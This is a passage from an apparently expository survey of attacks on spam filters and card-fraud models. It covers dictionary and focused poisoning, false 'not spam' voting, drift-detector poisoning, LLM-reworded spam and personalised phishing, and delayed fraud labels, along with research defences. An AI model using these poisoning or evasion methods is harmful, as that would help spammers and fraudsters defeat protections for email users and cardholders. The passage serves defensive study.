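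The other attack needs fewer words and is harder to notice. Nelson and colleagues describe a contractor who wants to stop a customer from seeing a rival's bid. He sends the customer spam that contains the rival's name, products and employees, and the filter learns to associate those words with spam. The bid then goes to the spam folder, where the customer may never look. The researchers tested this on 20 target emails and an inbox of 5,000. With 300 attack emails, an attacker who could guess 30% of the words in the target changed its classification 60% of the time. A well-informed attacker kept the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. *Reverse Bayesian Poisoning* (2017) applies the idea to online elections, where an attacker could quietly suppress emails from the voting system.

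Nelson and colleagues tried two defences. The first, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each new email before the filter learns from it. It trains small filters on 20 messages with and without the new email, then compares their errors on 50 others. In a trial with 120 ordinary spam emails and seven kinds of dictionary attack, RONI rejected every attack email and kept all the ordinary ones. Each dictionary email made the small filters misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, compared with at most 4.4 for ordinary spam. But RONI could not detect emails aimed at a particular future message, because it measures harm only on mail that has already arrived.

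The second defence is to move the filter's thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam and legitimate mail together, so if their order stays roughly the same, new thresholds can still separate them. With thresholds chosen from half the training mail, SpamBayes stopped putting legitimate emails in the spam folder. However, it classed almost all spam as unsure, even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the messages, so users would still have had to sort it themselves.

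### Doubts about poisoning in practice

Two years before those experiments, Graham-Cumming (2006) asked in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* whether anyone needed to worry about poisoning. He noticed that companies selling filters based on naive Bayes and its relatives said it hardly worked, while companies selling other filters said it did. He used "poisoning" for both evading a filter with added words and corrupting its training data.

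Graham-Cumming tried a new attack on a filter that retrained itself on every message, using its own decisions as labels. He sent it spam with a real spam header and a body of one invented eight-letter word, different each time. The filter counted each message as spam, so genuine spam words appeared in a smaller share of spam and looked less suspicious. The attack worked, but it took 341,700 extra emails to get 101 real spam messages through, about 3,400 for each. The owner could stop the attack by deleting rare words from the filter's records. Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was real but "either impractical or defeatable".

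Mason's experience supports this view. He helped develop an attack similar to the dictionary attack in 2004, and wrote in 2008 that he had not seen spammers use it since. They had little reason to, because a spammer earns money when his own messages arrive, and one who ruins a company's filter pays for an attack that also benefits every other spammer.

### False votes on webmail

A spammer benefits more directly if the filter learns that his messages are legitimate. Nelson and colleagues ruled this out by assuming that attack emails are always labelled "spam", but they noted that attacks with the opposite label could be more powerful. Webmail users supply labels by clicking "spam" or "not spam", so a spammer can open accounts and mark his own messages "not spam". Lowd and Meek had already listed malicious mislabelling as one possible source of error in their Hotmail data.

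In June 2010, Microsoft announced that it was suing a group of alleged spammers over such a scheme (Scarrow, 2010, *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*). It alleged that they had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark their spam as legitimate. The first defendant, Boris Mizhen, had settled an earlier Microsoft lawsuit by agreeing to pay $2 million and stop sending spam to Hotmail users, according to Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010). The group allegedly moved up to 200,000 of its own messages a day from junk folders to inboxes, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters*. An associate of Mizhen then cited these figures to Microsoft as evidence that the messages weren't spam, according to a passage of the MediaPost report preserved by the mailing-list archive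 MHonArc (2010). Microsoft believed him and unblocked the messages, according to its complaint.

The false votes could therefore help spammers by misleading the people who ran the service and by retraining the filter. A blog post by Microsoft (2010) explains how the retraining would work. Spammers first send a new message to their own accounts and vote for it there. Once the filter has learned to treat the content as clean, they send it to everybody else. According to the post, this takes a lot of manual work, and probably few spammers would bother.

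In *Spam or ham?* (2011), Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues studied four months of "not spam" votes at a large webmail provider. They found that spammers were using bots to vote from hijacked accounts, which let the spammers' network addresses keep sending for longer. By grouping accounts with similar voting behaviour, they identified 1.1 million that spammers had probably taken over, with a false-positive rate of 0.17%. Their method was nearly ten times as effective as existing clustering methods, which were designed to find accounts that send spam.

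Word to the Wise's *Beware the TINS Army* (2010) warned a bulk sender that Yahoo, Hotmail and AOL already watched for people who opened hundreds or thousands of accounts to mark their own mail as "not spam". Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, writes that Google still regularly saw advanced spam groups report huge amounts of spam as "not spam", with at least four large campaigns against Gmail between late November 2017 and early 2018. He gives no figures for how much spam got through as a result. On its site Securelist, the security company Kaspersky calls poisoning far more dangerous than evasion for one of its own anti-spam models, because outsiders can't interact with that model directly.

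Graham-Cumming's verdict therefore holds up fairly well for attacks that rely on the words in spam, but not for attacks that use false labels. Spammers repeatedly tried false labeling on a large scale, but the evidence that it worked is weaker, and the most specific example comes from allegations in a lawsuit.

Bursztein recommends three precautions. A provider should limit how much any user or small group can contribute to the training data. Before switching to a retrained model, it should run the old and new versions on the same traffic and compare the results. It should also require the new model to classify a fixed, carefully checked set of examples correctly.

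A limit on each user's votes alone would probably not have stopped the alleged Hotmail scheme, because 200,000 votes a day spread over even one million accounts is only one vote per account every five days. Ramachandran and colleagues therefore looked for groups of accounts that behaved alike. The fixed set of examples has a weakness similar to RONI's, since it can reveal damage only to the kinds of mail it contains. If a spammer uses false votes to train the filter to accept a new advertisement, the retrained filter may still pass the test. Comparing the old and new models on live traffic could show that the new one would let through a large group of messages that the old one blocked, but someone then has to decide whether the old one was wrong to block them.

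### False alarms about drift

Some systems retrain only when a separate program, called a drift detector, reports that the data has changed. Many detectors track how often the model's decisions disagree with the labels. When errors become more common, the detector issues a warning, and the system starts to save recent cases. If errors keep rising, the system replaces the model with a new one trained on those cases.

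False labels can trigger retraining. Suppose users vote on 50,000 emails a day and disagree with the filter on 1,000 of them, an error rate of 2%. A spammer adds 5,000 "not spam" votes on his own blocked messages. The measured error rate rises to 6,000 in 55,000, or 11%, although the filter works as well as before. The detector reports drift, and the provider replaces a good filter with one trained on data in which at least 9% of the labels are false.

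Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, describe this kind of false alarm and two other dangers. If the data really is changing, an attacker can delay or even prevent the model's adaptation by injecting examples that contradict the change. And if experts can label only a few cases, fake changes can use up their time, because systems often send them the cases that look newest.

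Korycki and Krawczyk tested five standard drift detectors on 12 data streams, six artificial and the rest from fields such as physics and network security. In one experiment they changed the labels of 5% to 25% of the examples at random. In another they inserted up to 100 small groups of artificial examples, each group forming a consistent false pattern. All five detectors worked under light label-flipping but began to fail as it increased, and on many streams the model controlled by the detector became almost as inaccurate as random guessing. Their own detector, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent data and limits the influence of suspicious examples, showed no sharp decline even with a quarter of the labels wrong.

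None of the streams contained spam or payment fraud, and nobody was trying to defeat the new detector. Korycki and Krawczyk stress that poisoning differs from noise because an attacker designs it to do harm, but random label changes are closer to noise. An attacker who knew how the detector worked might do more damage with fewer examples.

Their approach also assumes that real drift has no malicious cause and that malicious data misrepresents the world. That distinction is hard to apply to spam. A padded email is malicious, but it is also a true example of what spammers now send, so the filter has to learn from it. Learning from it can also make the filter treat ordinary words as suspicious. A detector that dismissed every change caused by an opponent would keep the filter from adapting to new spam.

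## Email spam against successive filters, from 1998 to the present

In the experiments with padded spam, researchers played the spammer for one or two rounds of adaptation. For *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Guerra, Guedes and colleagues instead ran real spam received between 1998 and 2010 through six versions of one filter, released between 2002 and 2009, to see how spam changed once a filter could recognise it.

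### Six filters and twelve years of spam

The filter was SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source program. Its developers write rules that each detect one sign of spam, such as a misspelling of "Viagra" or a subject line in capitals. Each rule has a score. The filter adds up the scores of the rules that a message matches and treats the message as spam if the total exceeds a threshold, usually 5. The first of the six versions had 655 rules. Over the next five, the developers added 1,088 rules and removed 1,268, which left 475.

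The 2.2 million spam messages came from the Spam Archive, which Bruce Guenter has collected since 1998 using addresses that exist only to attract spam. Guerra and colleagues ran every version of the filter on every message, so they tested a 2003 filter on 2009 spam and a 2009 filter on 2003 spam. They switched off the rules that used outside information, such as blacklists of senders, because they could not always get the lists from past years.

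For each version, they first counted how many of its new rules an average message matched. For five of the six versions, the count fell after the version came out. The exception was version 3.3.0, which was less than a year old when the data ended. The new rules in the oldest version lost their effect most slowly, which suggests that some early tactics lasted a long time.

They then asked which complete version matched the most rules in each message. Version 3.2.0, released in January 2007, was the best for more than 65% of spam from 2006 but less than 30% of spam from 2007. Most of the other versions also did best on spam from the year before their release.

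Spammers kept using old tactics alongside new ones. In early 2010, version 3.3.0 worked best on 60% of spam and version 3.2.0 on more than 15%, while versions from 2005 or earlier worked best on up to a quarter. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some spammers used old mailing software or still believed that old tricks worked. They warn that a filter designed against a single evolving spammer, as in most game models, may start letting old spam through again as it adapts to new spam.

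### Rule matches and detection rates

The fall from 65% to 30% means that another version matched more rules, most likely version 3.3.0, whose developers had already seen the spam of 2007. It doesn't mean that version 3.2.0 missed more spam that year, because a message that matches four rules in one version and seven in another may exceed the spam threshold in both.

Guerra and colleagues also sorted the messages into four groups by which versions scored them above the threshold. The last row below combines the groups, weighted by size.

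| Group | Share of spam | 2.4.3 (2002) | 2.6.4 (2003) | 3.0.0 (2004) | 3.1.0 (2005) | 3.2.0 (2007) | 3.3.0 (2009) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for every version | 41% | 57% | 79% | 83% | 88% | 98% | 97% |
| Easy for the last two | 36% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 22% | 100% | 99% |
| Easy only for the last | 12% | 18% | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Hard for every version | 11% | 17% | 15% | 2% | 2% | 33% | 0% |
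| All spam | 100% | 30% | 39% | 35% | 44% | 80% | 87% |

The second group became the most common kind of spam around 2004, and SpamAssassin's rules did not catch it reliably until 2007. It still made up almost half of all spam at the end of the study, although two successive versions of SpamAssassin had caught nearly all of it. Many spammers evidently did not react within three years.

These percentages are rough estimates of how well the filter worked. A mail server that also used blacklists would have caught more spam. The archive contains no legitimate mail, so it can't be used to measure false positives, and a version of the filter could have caught more spam simply by being stricter.

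The cause of the decline after each release is also uncertain. Guerra and colleagues think spammers dropped tactics after noticing that filters detected them. But developers write rules for spam they have already seen, so even if spam campaigns came and went for reasons unrelated to filters, new rules would match the most spam around their release and less later. To separate the two explanations, one would have to compare these tactics with others that were equally common at the time but had no rule against them.

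The archive also changed. Wang, Irani and Pu (2014), in *Is Email Business Dying?*, studied the same archive up to 2013 and found a spike in volume in 2006. Guenter attributed the spike to a trap with a wildcard address, which received more and more spam. He later disabled the trap because most of its mail duplicated other spam. Version 3.2.0 therefore did best in a year with an unusual mix of messages, and losing the trap may account for part of the drop in 2007.

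### Tactics that died out and tactics that survived

In 2006, Pu and Webb had followed individual spam techniques over time, using a single version of SpamAssassin. They described a technique as "extinct" when its use fell to nearly zero, and wrote of "co-existence" when spammers kept using a technique that filters could detect. Guerra and colleagues looked for the same patterns by comparing how common each technique was before and after SpamAssassin first had a rule against it. These are some of the largest changes:

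| Sign of spam | First version with the rule | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid Outlook message ID | 2.6.4 | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 2.4.3 | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line in capitals | 2.4.3 | 13% | 1% |
| Sending computer gives a name made of four numbers | 3.2.0 | 2% | 9% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2.6.x | 1% | 5% |

Most techniques became less common after a rule appeared. Those that nearly vanished include careless forgeries and habits of style, which a spammer can easily correct. Five of the ten persistent signs that Guerra and colleagues list concern how the sending computer identifies itself to the mail server. Spammers often sent mail through hijacked home computers and presumably could not easily disguise that. This would fit the simulations by Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues, in which opponents left a feature alone if it was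 too hard to change.

One of Pu and Webb's examples shows how hard it is to establish why a spam trick declines. Spammers hid suspicious words among HTML code, the formatting language of web pages. This trick became popular in 2003 and slowly declined from the end of that year. Pu and Webb attributed the decline to better filters. Guerra and colleagues found that SpamAssassin's rules against the trick first appeared in version 3.0.0, in 2004, and took this as support for that explanation. But the decline had begun months before that version came out. Other filters may have caught the trick earlier, or spammers may have given it up for other reasons.

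In *Spam Construction Trends* (2008), Irwin and Friedman repeated Pu and Webb's study with 169,274 spam messages from a private mail server and a network of schools, covering 2003 to 2007. Pu and Webb had not published their exact criteria, so Irwin and Friedman wrote their own formulas. They classed 51% of the techniques as extinct (48% in the original study), 31% as co-existing (13%) and 18% as mixed or fluctuating (39%).

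The formula also counts consistently absent techniques as extinct, which makes the close agreement on extinction less meaningful. The two studies used different versions of SpamAssassin, and only 383 of the roughly 795 tests in the older series remained in the newer one. Irwin and Friedman acknowledge that such differences severely limit the comparison.

Some tactics survived even though spammers could read the rule against them. SpamAssassin's developers had debated whether to keep new rules secret, since anyone can inspect open-source code. In *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005), Mason examined a rule that recognised an unusual format in the markers that separate the parts of an email. It matched 17% of the project's spam and no legitimate mail. A contributor proposed it publicly in May 2004, and it entered the official release four months later. The rule worked about equally well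 throughout that period, then declined slowly, but it still matched a good portion of spam in May 2005.

Mason picked a successful rule to show that some last, so it isn't typical. He suggests that spammers didn't react to it because many may have used pirated mailing software they couldn't update, and because SpamAssassin may have mattered less to them than AOL's filters, which covered far more potential customers.

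### How quickly spam changes

In 2004, Sullivan told a conference at MIT that rapid change in spam was a myth. He had analysed the spam of Thomas Juntunen, who had saved all he received since late 2000. Guerra and colleagues put the sample at 2,500 messages, while Juntunen (2004) mentions some 12,000 in a message to the SpamBayes developers' list. Sullivan recorded which SpamAssassin rules each message matched and combined the results into two measures. The first captured 70% of the information in the data and stayed stable over time, while the second captured 16% and changed.

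This evidence comes from one person's mailbox and covers only the properties that SpamAssassin's rules checked, so a new trick with no rule against it would hardly have registered. Small changes in spam can also have a large effect on a filter. If spammers alter only the few properties that get their messages blocked, many more messages get through even though most of each message stays the same.

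In *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009) measured how a filter's error changed as its training mail aged. They used mail from two people, covering eight months for one and eleven for the other. They trained a logistic regression filter on a single month of mail and tested it on the most recent month, then repeated this with progressively older training mail. They measured error as the chance that the filter would give a random legitimate message a higher spam score than a random spam message. For the second person, this rose from about 0.015% with fresh training mail to about 0.025% with the oldest. The confidence interval ran from 0.005% to 0.05%, so the true difference could be larger or close to zero.

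A filter that used only an email's headers, the lines that record its sender, date and route, did almost as well as one that used the whole email. A filter that used only the body did much worse, and it deteriorated more as its training mail aged. Martins da Cruz and Cormack suggest that spammers rewrite the content to get past filters but keep sending it through the same networks of hijacked computers.

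Spam content can also change for reasons other than evading filters. Wang and colleagues found that "business news" was the most common topic in the Spam Archive until 2004, and that software, adult products, free offers, medicines and account notices each became the most common later. A spammer who switches from software to medicines may simply have a new customer. Spam volume can also change abruptly for outside reasons. In one of the mailboxes Martins da Cruz and Cormack used, it fell sharply when the hosting company McColo went offline in 2008.

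Filters therefore probably caused only part of the change in spam, and the evidence is better for some tactics than for others. Several forged headers disappeared soon after SpamAssassin began to check for them, which looks like a response. But spam that its rules caught almost perfectly also persisted for a long time, which shows that many spammers either didn't notice or earned enough elsewhere. None of these studies can show how much of the change filters caused, because none includes data on what spammers did when there was no filter.

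### Testing filters in time order

Because spam changes over time, the way researchers divide their data into training and test sets affects their results. Suppose a spammer sends 1,000 nearly identical messages on one day in June. If a researcher shuffles a year of mail and uses half of it for training, about 500 of those messages end up in the training data, and the filter easily recognises the others. A filter in actual use would have had to classify the first message without having been trained on any of them. Cormack and Bratko showed in 2006 that tests in chronological order are more accurate than tests that ignore order.

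From 2005 to 2007, the spam competitions of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly US evaluation of search and filtering methods, tested filters by having them judge each message as it arrived and then learn from the correct label. Cormack and Lynam's *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation* counts false positives and false negatives separately. Lynam (2009) credits the adoption of these testing methods, at TREC and elsewhere, with a substantial improvement in filters. The tests still overstate a filter's performance if it receives every label immediately, because real users report spam late or not at all.

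A filter can also learn the wrong distinction if its training spam and legitimate mail come from different periods. Martins da Cruz and Cormack retrained a filter on recent spam but older legitimate mail, as a provider might if it had plenty of fresh spam from traps but few fresh messages from its users. The filter then blocked far more legitimate mail, because it had learned to recognise new messages instead of spam. Deleting the dates did not solve the problem, since server names, software versions and automatically generated message IDs also revealed a message's age. Once the researchers removed those clues too, training on a mix of old and new mail worked well.

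A similar problem affects a later study of the Spam Archive. In *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam*, Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda (2018) trained filters on the spam of single years from 2000 to 2016 and tested each on the other years. The filter from 2000, which was trained on far less spam than the others, lost accuracy rapidly after 2001, but those from 2005, 2010 and 2015 did well on every year. These results seem to support Sullivan's view that spam changes slowly, but the legitimate mail in every test came from one company, Enron, and dated from around 2000 and 2001. Some of the strongest signs of spam were character encodings that became common later. A filter could therefore do well on this test by treating anything modern as spam, but it would then fail on modern legitimate mail.

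### From yearly releases to continuous updates

SpamAssassin's developers were slow compared with a spammer who could change his message in an afternoon. The six versions that Guerra and colleagues tested came out between 9 and 29 months apart. In 2006, the project added sa-update, a tool that let mail servers download new rules between releases. After 2006, release dates therefore no longer marked when new rules reached users, which is another reason for caution about the study.

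Commercial filters moved towards constant revision at about the same time. In 2007, *Continual feature selection*, by Sharma, Myers and Lewis, reported that a filter at the email security company Proofpoint might use hundreds of thousands of features, and that a very important one could become irrelevant within a few months. Keeping every feature would waste storage and slow the filter, so the company kept revising which ones to use. This goes further than retraining on a fixed list, which can change a word's weight but can't take account of a word that isn't on the list.

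Large webmail providers could respond even faster. They run the filter on their own servers, so an update takes effect for every user at once, and their users supply labels by reporting spam. Retraining on these reports exposed providers to false votes, and even honest reports arrive only after some spam has reached inboxes.

Cloudflare, which sells email security, now tries to shorten that delay with large language models. It uses them to find new wordings in malicious sales emails, then uses the findings to refine a smaller, faster model that blocks the emails. The company can then update the smaller model before many users have reported emails that got through. It still depends on those reports when the large language models miss a new kind of message.

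### Gmail's text encoder and sender authentication

Some changes to filters are meant to make evasion harder by blocking every variation of a trick. Google (2023) described one such change to Gmail. Spammers replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, insert invisible characters or misspell words. A person can still read the result, but a filter with a fixed vocabulary may not recognize it. A rule like SpamAssassin's list of "Viagra" misspellings catches only the versions that somebody thought of.

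Gmail's new encoder, RETVec, turns each word into a list of numbers based on its characters. Google trained it on deliberately altered text, so a word and its misspelled versions receive similar numbers. The spam filter works from those numbers, so it can treat "Viagra" and a disguised version as nearly the same word. In tests reported in *RETVec* (2023), text classifiers that used the encoder were up to 15% more resilient when a fifth of the words contained typos, and over 10% less susceptible to attacks that alter characters.

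Google reported that switching to RETVec raised Gmail's spam detection rate by 38% over the baseline, lowered its false positive rate by 19.4%, and cut the filter's use of specialised processors by 83%. Because both kinds of error fell, the gain can't have come only from lowering the filter's threshold. But Google didn't publish the baseline rate, so we can't tell how much spam still got through. It is also unclear whether the gain lasted once spammers had time to respond. RETVec doesn't address spammers who rewrite their messages in different, correctly spelled words.

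Sender authentication relies on evidence outside the text. Since February 2024, Gmail has required anyone who sends more than about 5,000 emails a day to its users to prove that the messages come from the domain they name. Yahoo introduced similar rules at the same time. The sender publishes records that list the servers allowed to send its mail and adds a digital signature that the recipient's provider can check. Bulk senders must also make it easy to unsubscribe and keep their spam complaint rate low.

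These rules make it harder to impersonate a bank's domain, but they do not show that a sender is honest, because a spammer can register his own domain and authenticate his mail correctly. Doing so gives him a traceable identity, though, and if users complain, the provider can block the domain regardless of what later messages contain. To continue, he has to obtain another domain and send enough mail from it before complaints get it blocked too.

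### Spam written by machines

Language models make it easy to reword a message. Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda, made the first large measurement of the models' use in real attacks. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, they analysed hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. The emails were not labelled as human- or machine-written, so the researchers assumed that people had written everything sent before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They used those earlier emails to measure the false-alarm rate of software that detects machine-written text.

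Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) estimates that language models were writing at least 51% of the spam by April 2025. The share was only 14% for business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a colleague or supplier to request a payment. The machine-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the others, but were no more urgent. Some were reworded versions of the same message, which suggests that spammers were testing which wording worked best. The researchers concluded that attackers mainly used the models to polish their emails and had not changed their tactics.

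Barracuda also thinks the better writing probably helps emails get past filters. The study can't confirm this, because it covers only emails that Barracuda's systems caught. If machine-written spam evaded those systems more often, the study would leave out the emails most relevant to the question.

For *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails* (2024), Josten and Weis took old spam that SpamAssassin recognised, asked GPT-3.5 to make it less aggressive and remove typical spam words, and sent it through the filter again. With the original headers mostly intact, 9.4% of 1,135 rewritten messages got through. When they instead replaced suspicious words from a list, only 0.4% did. GPT-3.5 may have done better because it rewrites whole sentences. Each rewrite cost about 0.17 cents.

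Josten and Weis give more prominence to a higher figure, 73.7%, from messages without most of their headers. But SpamAssassin had missed 91% of those messages before anyone rewrote them. The researchers kept only the 189 that it had caught, and tested 137 that the language model did not refuse to rewrite. The spam was also almost 20 years old, and they used the filter with its default settings. The lower figure is more relevant to a working mail server, which has the headers. It suggests that rewording helps a spammer only somewhat when the filter has other evidence.

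A test of commercial email services reported by Teesside University looks more worrying. It used 63 phishing emails, messages meant to trick people into giving up passwords or money, written by GPT-4. Gmail let 86% through and Outlook 96%, while Yahoo blocked 90%. Yahoo also marked 58% to 66% of legitimate machine-written emails as spam, so it may owe much of its success to flagging machine-written emails in general. The test also lacked the volume and user complaints that often help filters detect a real campaign. The results show that well-written phishing can reach an inbox, but not that machine-written phishing gets through more often than phishing written by people.

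Some evidence suggests that detectors can handle machine-written phishing. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes an earlier detector trained only on older phishing and legitimate mail. On 333 machine-written emails aimed at particular people, it reached an F1 score of 91%, a measure that combines the share of phishing caught with the share of alerts that are correct. Language models can also detect phishing themselves. Heiding and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now several generations old, identified 97.25% of phishing emails with no false positives. Models did much better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked what its intention was.

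Language models have most clearly helped attackers by making it less work to target individuals. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with 7,700 participants. Starting from each person's email address, an automated system searched the web for personal details and wrote an email around them. These emails received almost three times as many clicks as generic phishing. The generic emails did equally well whether a person or a language model had written them, so fluent writing alone did not account for the effect. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compares generated messages with real phishing emails and similarly finds that the generated ones stood out mainly for their use of details from social media.

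Filters usually benefit from spammers sending the same message to many people. Personalised emails could weaken this advantage, because one user's report would be less useful for identifying the next spam email. The links, sending servers and domains may still repeat, because they cost more to replace than the text. A provider could also have a language model read every incoming email, but that would be much slower and more expensive than using a small classifier. This is presumably why Cloudflare uses its language models to find new variants and a smaller model for blocking.

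## Card fraud models that learn the truth weeks late

Spam filters can learn from users' reports within hours, but a bank may have to wait weeks for a cardholder to notice a fraudulent payment and dispute it. By the time the bank's detection model has a label for the payment, the thief may have used the same method many times.

### Cloned phones in New York

Mobile phone companies had a similar problem in the 1990s. Phones then regularly transmitted two identification numbers without encryption. A thief could pick them up with fairly cheap equipment and program them into another phone, and the network would bill that phone's calls to the original customer. Often nobody noticed the fraud until the customer saw the bill.

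Companies could adjust their detection software by hand, but this took a lot of trial and error, and thieves kept changing their methods in response. Fawcett and Provost (1997), in *Adaptive Fraud Detection*, warned that the fraud might look quite different by the time an analyst had finished. At the phone company NYNEX, they wrote a program that built a detector automatically from call records, in three steps:

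1. It compared the fraudulent and legitimate calls on each defrauded account and looked for rules that separated them, such as "calls at night from the Bronx". It kept 99 rules that recurred across accounts.
2. It turned each rule into monitors that compared an account with its own past. Suppose a customer usually spent five minutes a night on calls from the Bronx, with a standard deviation of two minutes. A night with 15 minutes would then score (15 − 5) / 2 = 5.
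3. It selected the 11 most useful monitors and learned how much weight to give each one and what total should raise an alarm.

The second step matters because a call from the Bronx is normal for someone who lives there. Fawcett and Provost had tried to classify single calls without this context and had no success.

They tested the detectors on sets of 5,000 account-days (one day's calls on one account), with fraud in a fifth of the account-days. They assumed a false alarm cost $5 and each minute of missed fraud cost 40 cents.

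| Detector | Cost of errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No alarms at all | $18,111 | 80% |
| Overlapping calls and impossibly fast journeys | $17,578 | 82% |
| Unusually high usage | $6,938 | 85% |
| Thirteen hand-made profiling methods | $6,557 | 88% |
| Automatically built detector | $5,403 | 91% |
| Hand-made and automatic methods together | $5,078 | 91% |

The automatic detector's errors cost 18% less than those of the hand-made methods. However, simply looking for jumps in usage saved 88% as much as the detector did, compared with doing nothing, although many of the false alarms would have annoyed the company's best customers. The comparison shows that a program could replace hand-tuning, but it doesn't measure how well the detector would have kept up with new fraud methods, because the training and test accounts came from the same four months.

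The labels came from a database of calls that the company had credited to customers as fraudulent. Fawcett and Provost waited two weeks before collecting the data so that more fraud would come to light. The labels were still unreliable, because the customer and the company agreed on a range of dates and the company credited most calls within it. In early experiments, the program also picked out a cell site number of 0 as an excellent sign of fraud, because the crediting process sometimes erased the real number. A detector that relied on this sign would have recognised only fraud that somebody had already found.

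### One payment, from the terminal to the chargeback

Card issuers still compare customers with their own past behaviour, but they combine this with several other checks. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a typical system, based on the one their industrial partner used. Suppose a thief uses stolen card details to spend €180 at an online shop:

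1. The payment terminal's software checks that the card is active and that the payment is within its balance and spending limit. This takes a few milliseconds.
2. Blocking rules refuse payments that are clearly fraudulent. One might refuse any online payment to an unsecured website. Investigators write these rules by hand and try to make sure that they rarely stop an honest customer. The thief's payment doesn't match any of them, so it goes through.
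3. The system adds features that describe the cardholder's habits, such as average spending, payments per day and the location of recent purchases.
4. Hand-written scoring rules and the detection model each score the payment. A scoring rule might give 0.95 to a payment made less than an hour after one on another continent. The model estimates the probability of fraud from many features at once.
5. The payments with the highest scores enter a queue of alerts. Investigators work through the queue and phone the cardholders. If a cardholder confirms a fraud, they block the card and label its recent payments.
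6. If the payment never reaches the investigators, the bank learns of the fraud only when the cardholder disputes it. The dispute may lead to a chargeback, which reverses the payment. If nobody disputes the payment within a set period, such as a month, the system records it as legitimate.

In this design, the model scores a payment only after the system has authorised it, so it can stop the thief's next purchase but not the first. The Microsoft system described by Mao and colleagues scores a purchase before approving it.

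The last step can also create false labels. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues, 2021) defines label delay as the time between a case's arrival and its label's arrival, and treats a label that never arrives as infinitely delayed. The card issuer instead assumes that a payment nobody reports is honest. If a cardholder overlooks a fraudulent payment, the model later learns from it as an example of honest spending.

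### Quick labels and late labels

The issuer therefore receives two kinds of labels. Investigators quickly label a few payments, those on cards they have just checked. Labels for all other payments arrive late, either through disputes or when the waiting period ends. The same group had already described this split in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (2015). Most other researchers assumed that every label arrived by the next day.

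Dal Pozzolo and colleagues train a separate model on each kind. For a payment x, the feedback model, trained on the quick labels, gives a probability of fraud P_F, and the delayed model, trained on the late labels, gives P_D. The combined score is

P(fraud | x) = w · P_F(fraud | x) + (1 − w) · P_D(fraud | x)

where w is a weight between 0 and 1.

They tested this on more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that the late labels arrived after seven days. Each day they retrained the feedback model on the last 15 days of quick labels and the delayed model on the most recent eight days for which late labels existed. Both models were random forests, which average the results of many decision trees. The main measure was precision, the share of checked cards that turned out to be fraudulent.

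A simpler approach is to pool all the labels and train one model. In both datasets, this gave less precise alerts than the combined score with w = 0.5. One reason is that the late labels in a pooled training set greatly outnumber the recent ones from investigators. The larger dataset had about 180,000 payments a day, so eight days of late labels covered some 1.4 million payments, while investigators had checked only 100 cards a day.

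The two kinds of labels also train a model for different tasks. Late labels cover ordinary payments, most of which look nothing like fraud, while quick labels cover payments that already looked suspicious. The feedback model therefore learns to tell fraud from honest payments that resemble it, which is the distinction investigators need when they decide which card to check next. Even on its own, it gave more precise alerts than the delayed or the pooled model. But it was by far the worst at ranking all payments by risk, since its training data included so few ordinary ones.

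The researchers also joined nonconsecutive months to create ten streams, each with an abrupt change in the middle. After the change, precision fell by 7.7% with the combined score and by 12.5% with the delayed model alone. The weight w mattered little unless it was extreme. The best weight for each day, picked in hindsight, averaged about 0.52 and barely improved on 0.5.

Equal weighting may still be a disadvantage against new kinds of fraud. The queue has room only for payments with combined scores close to 1, so a payment needs a high score from both models. If the feedback model has learned to detect a new method and gives a payment 1.0, but the delayed model gives it 0.2, the combined score is 0.6. Such a payment would probably not reach the investigators until the delayed model had been trained on labelled examples of the new method. A higher w would raise the payment's score, but it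 would also give more weight to a model trained on little ordinary spending.

Quick labels made up for a longer delay. When the researchers assumed that late labels took 15 days but gave the feedback model 30 days of quick labels, precision was higher than in the original test. Detection also improved when investigators could check more than 100 cards a day. An issuer that hires investigators therefore gets better training data as well as more checks.

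Precision is a poor guide to whether a model is keeping up, because it depends on how much fraud there is to find. In the larger dataset it peaked in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards, and was low in October 2014, when there were fewest. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues correct for this by dividing precision by the highest value possible that day. Suppose investigators check 100 cards and find 40 of the day's 50 fraudulent ones. Precision is 40%, but no model could have exceeded 50%, so the corrected figure is 80%. The correction requires the total number of fraudulent cards, which the issuer doesn't know until the late labels arrive.

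### Six thousand frauds before the first late label

Suppose thieves find a method that a bank's model doesn't recognise and use it for 200 of the bank's 200,000 daily payments. Investigators review none of these payments, so each label takes 30 days to arrive. By the time the first labels arrive, the thieves have made 30 × 200 = 6,000 fraudulent payments, worth €600,000 at €100 each.

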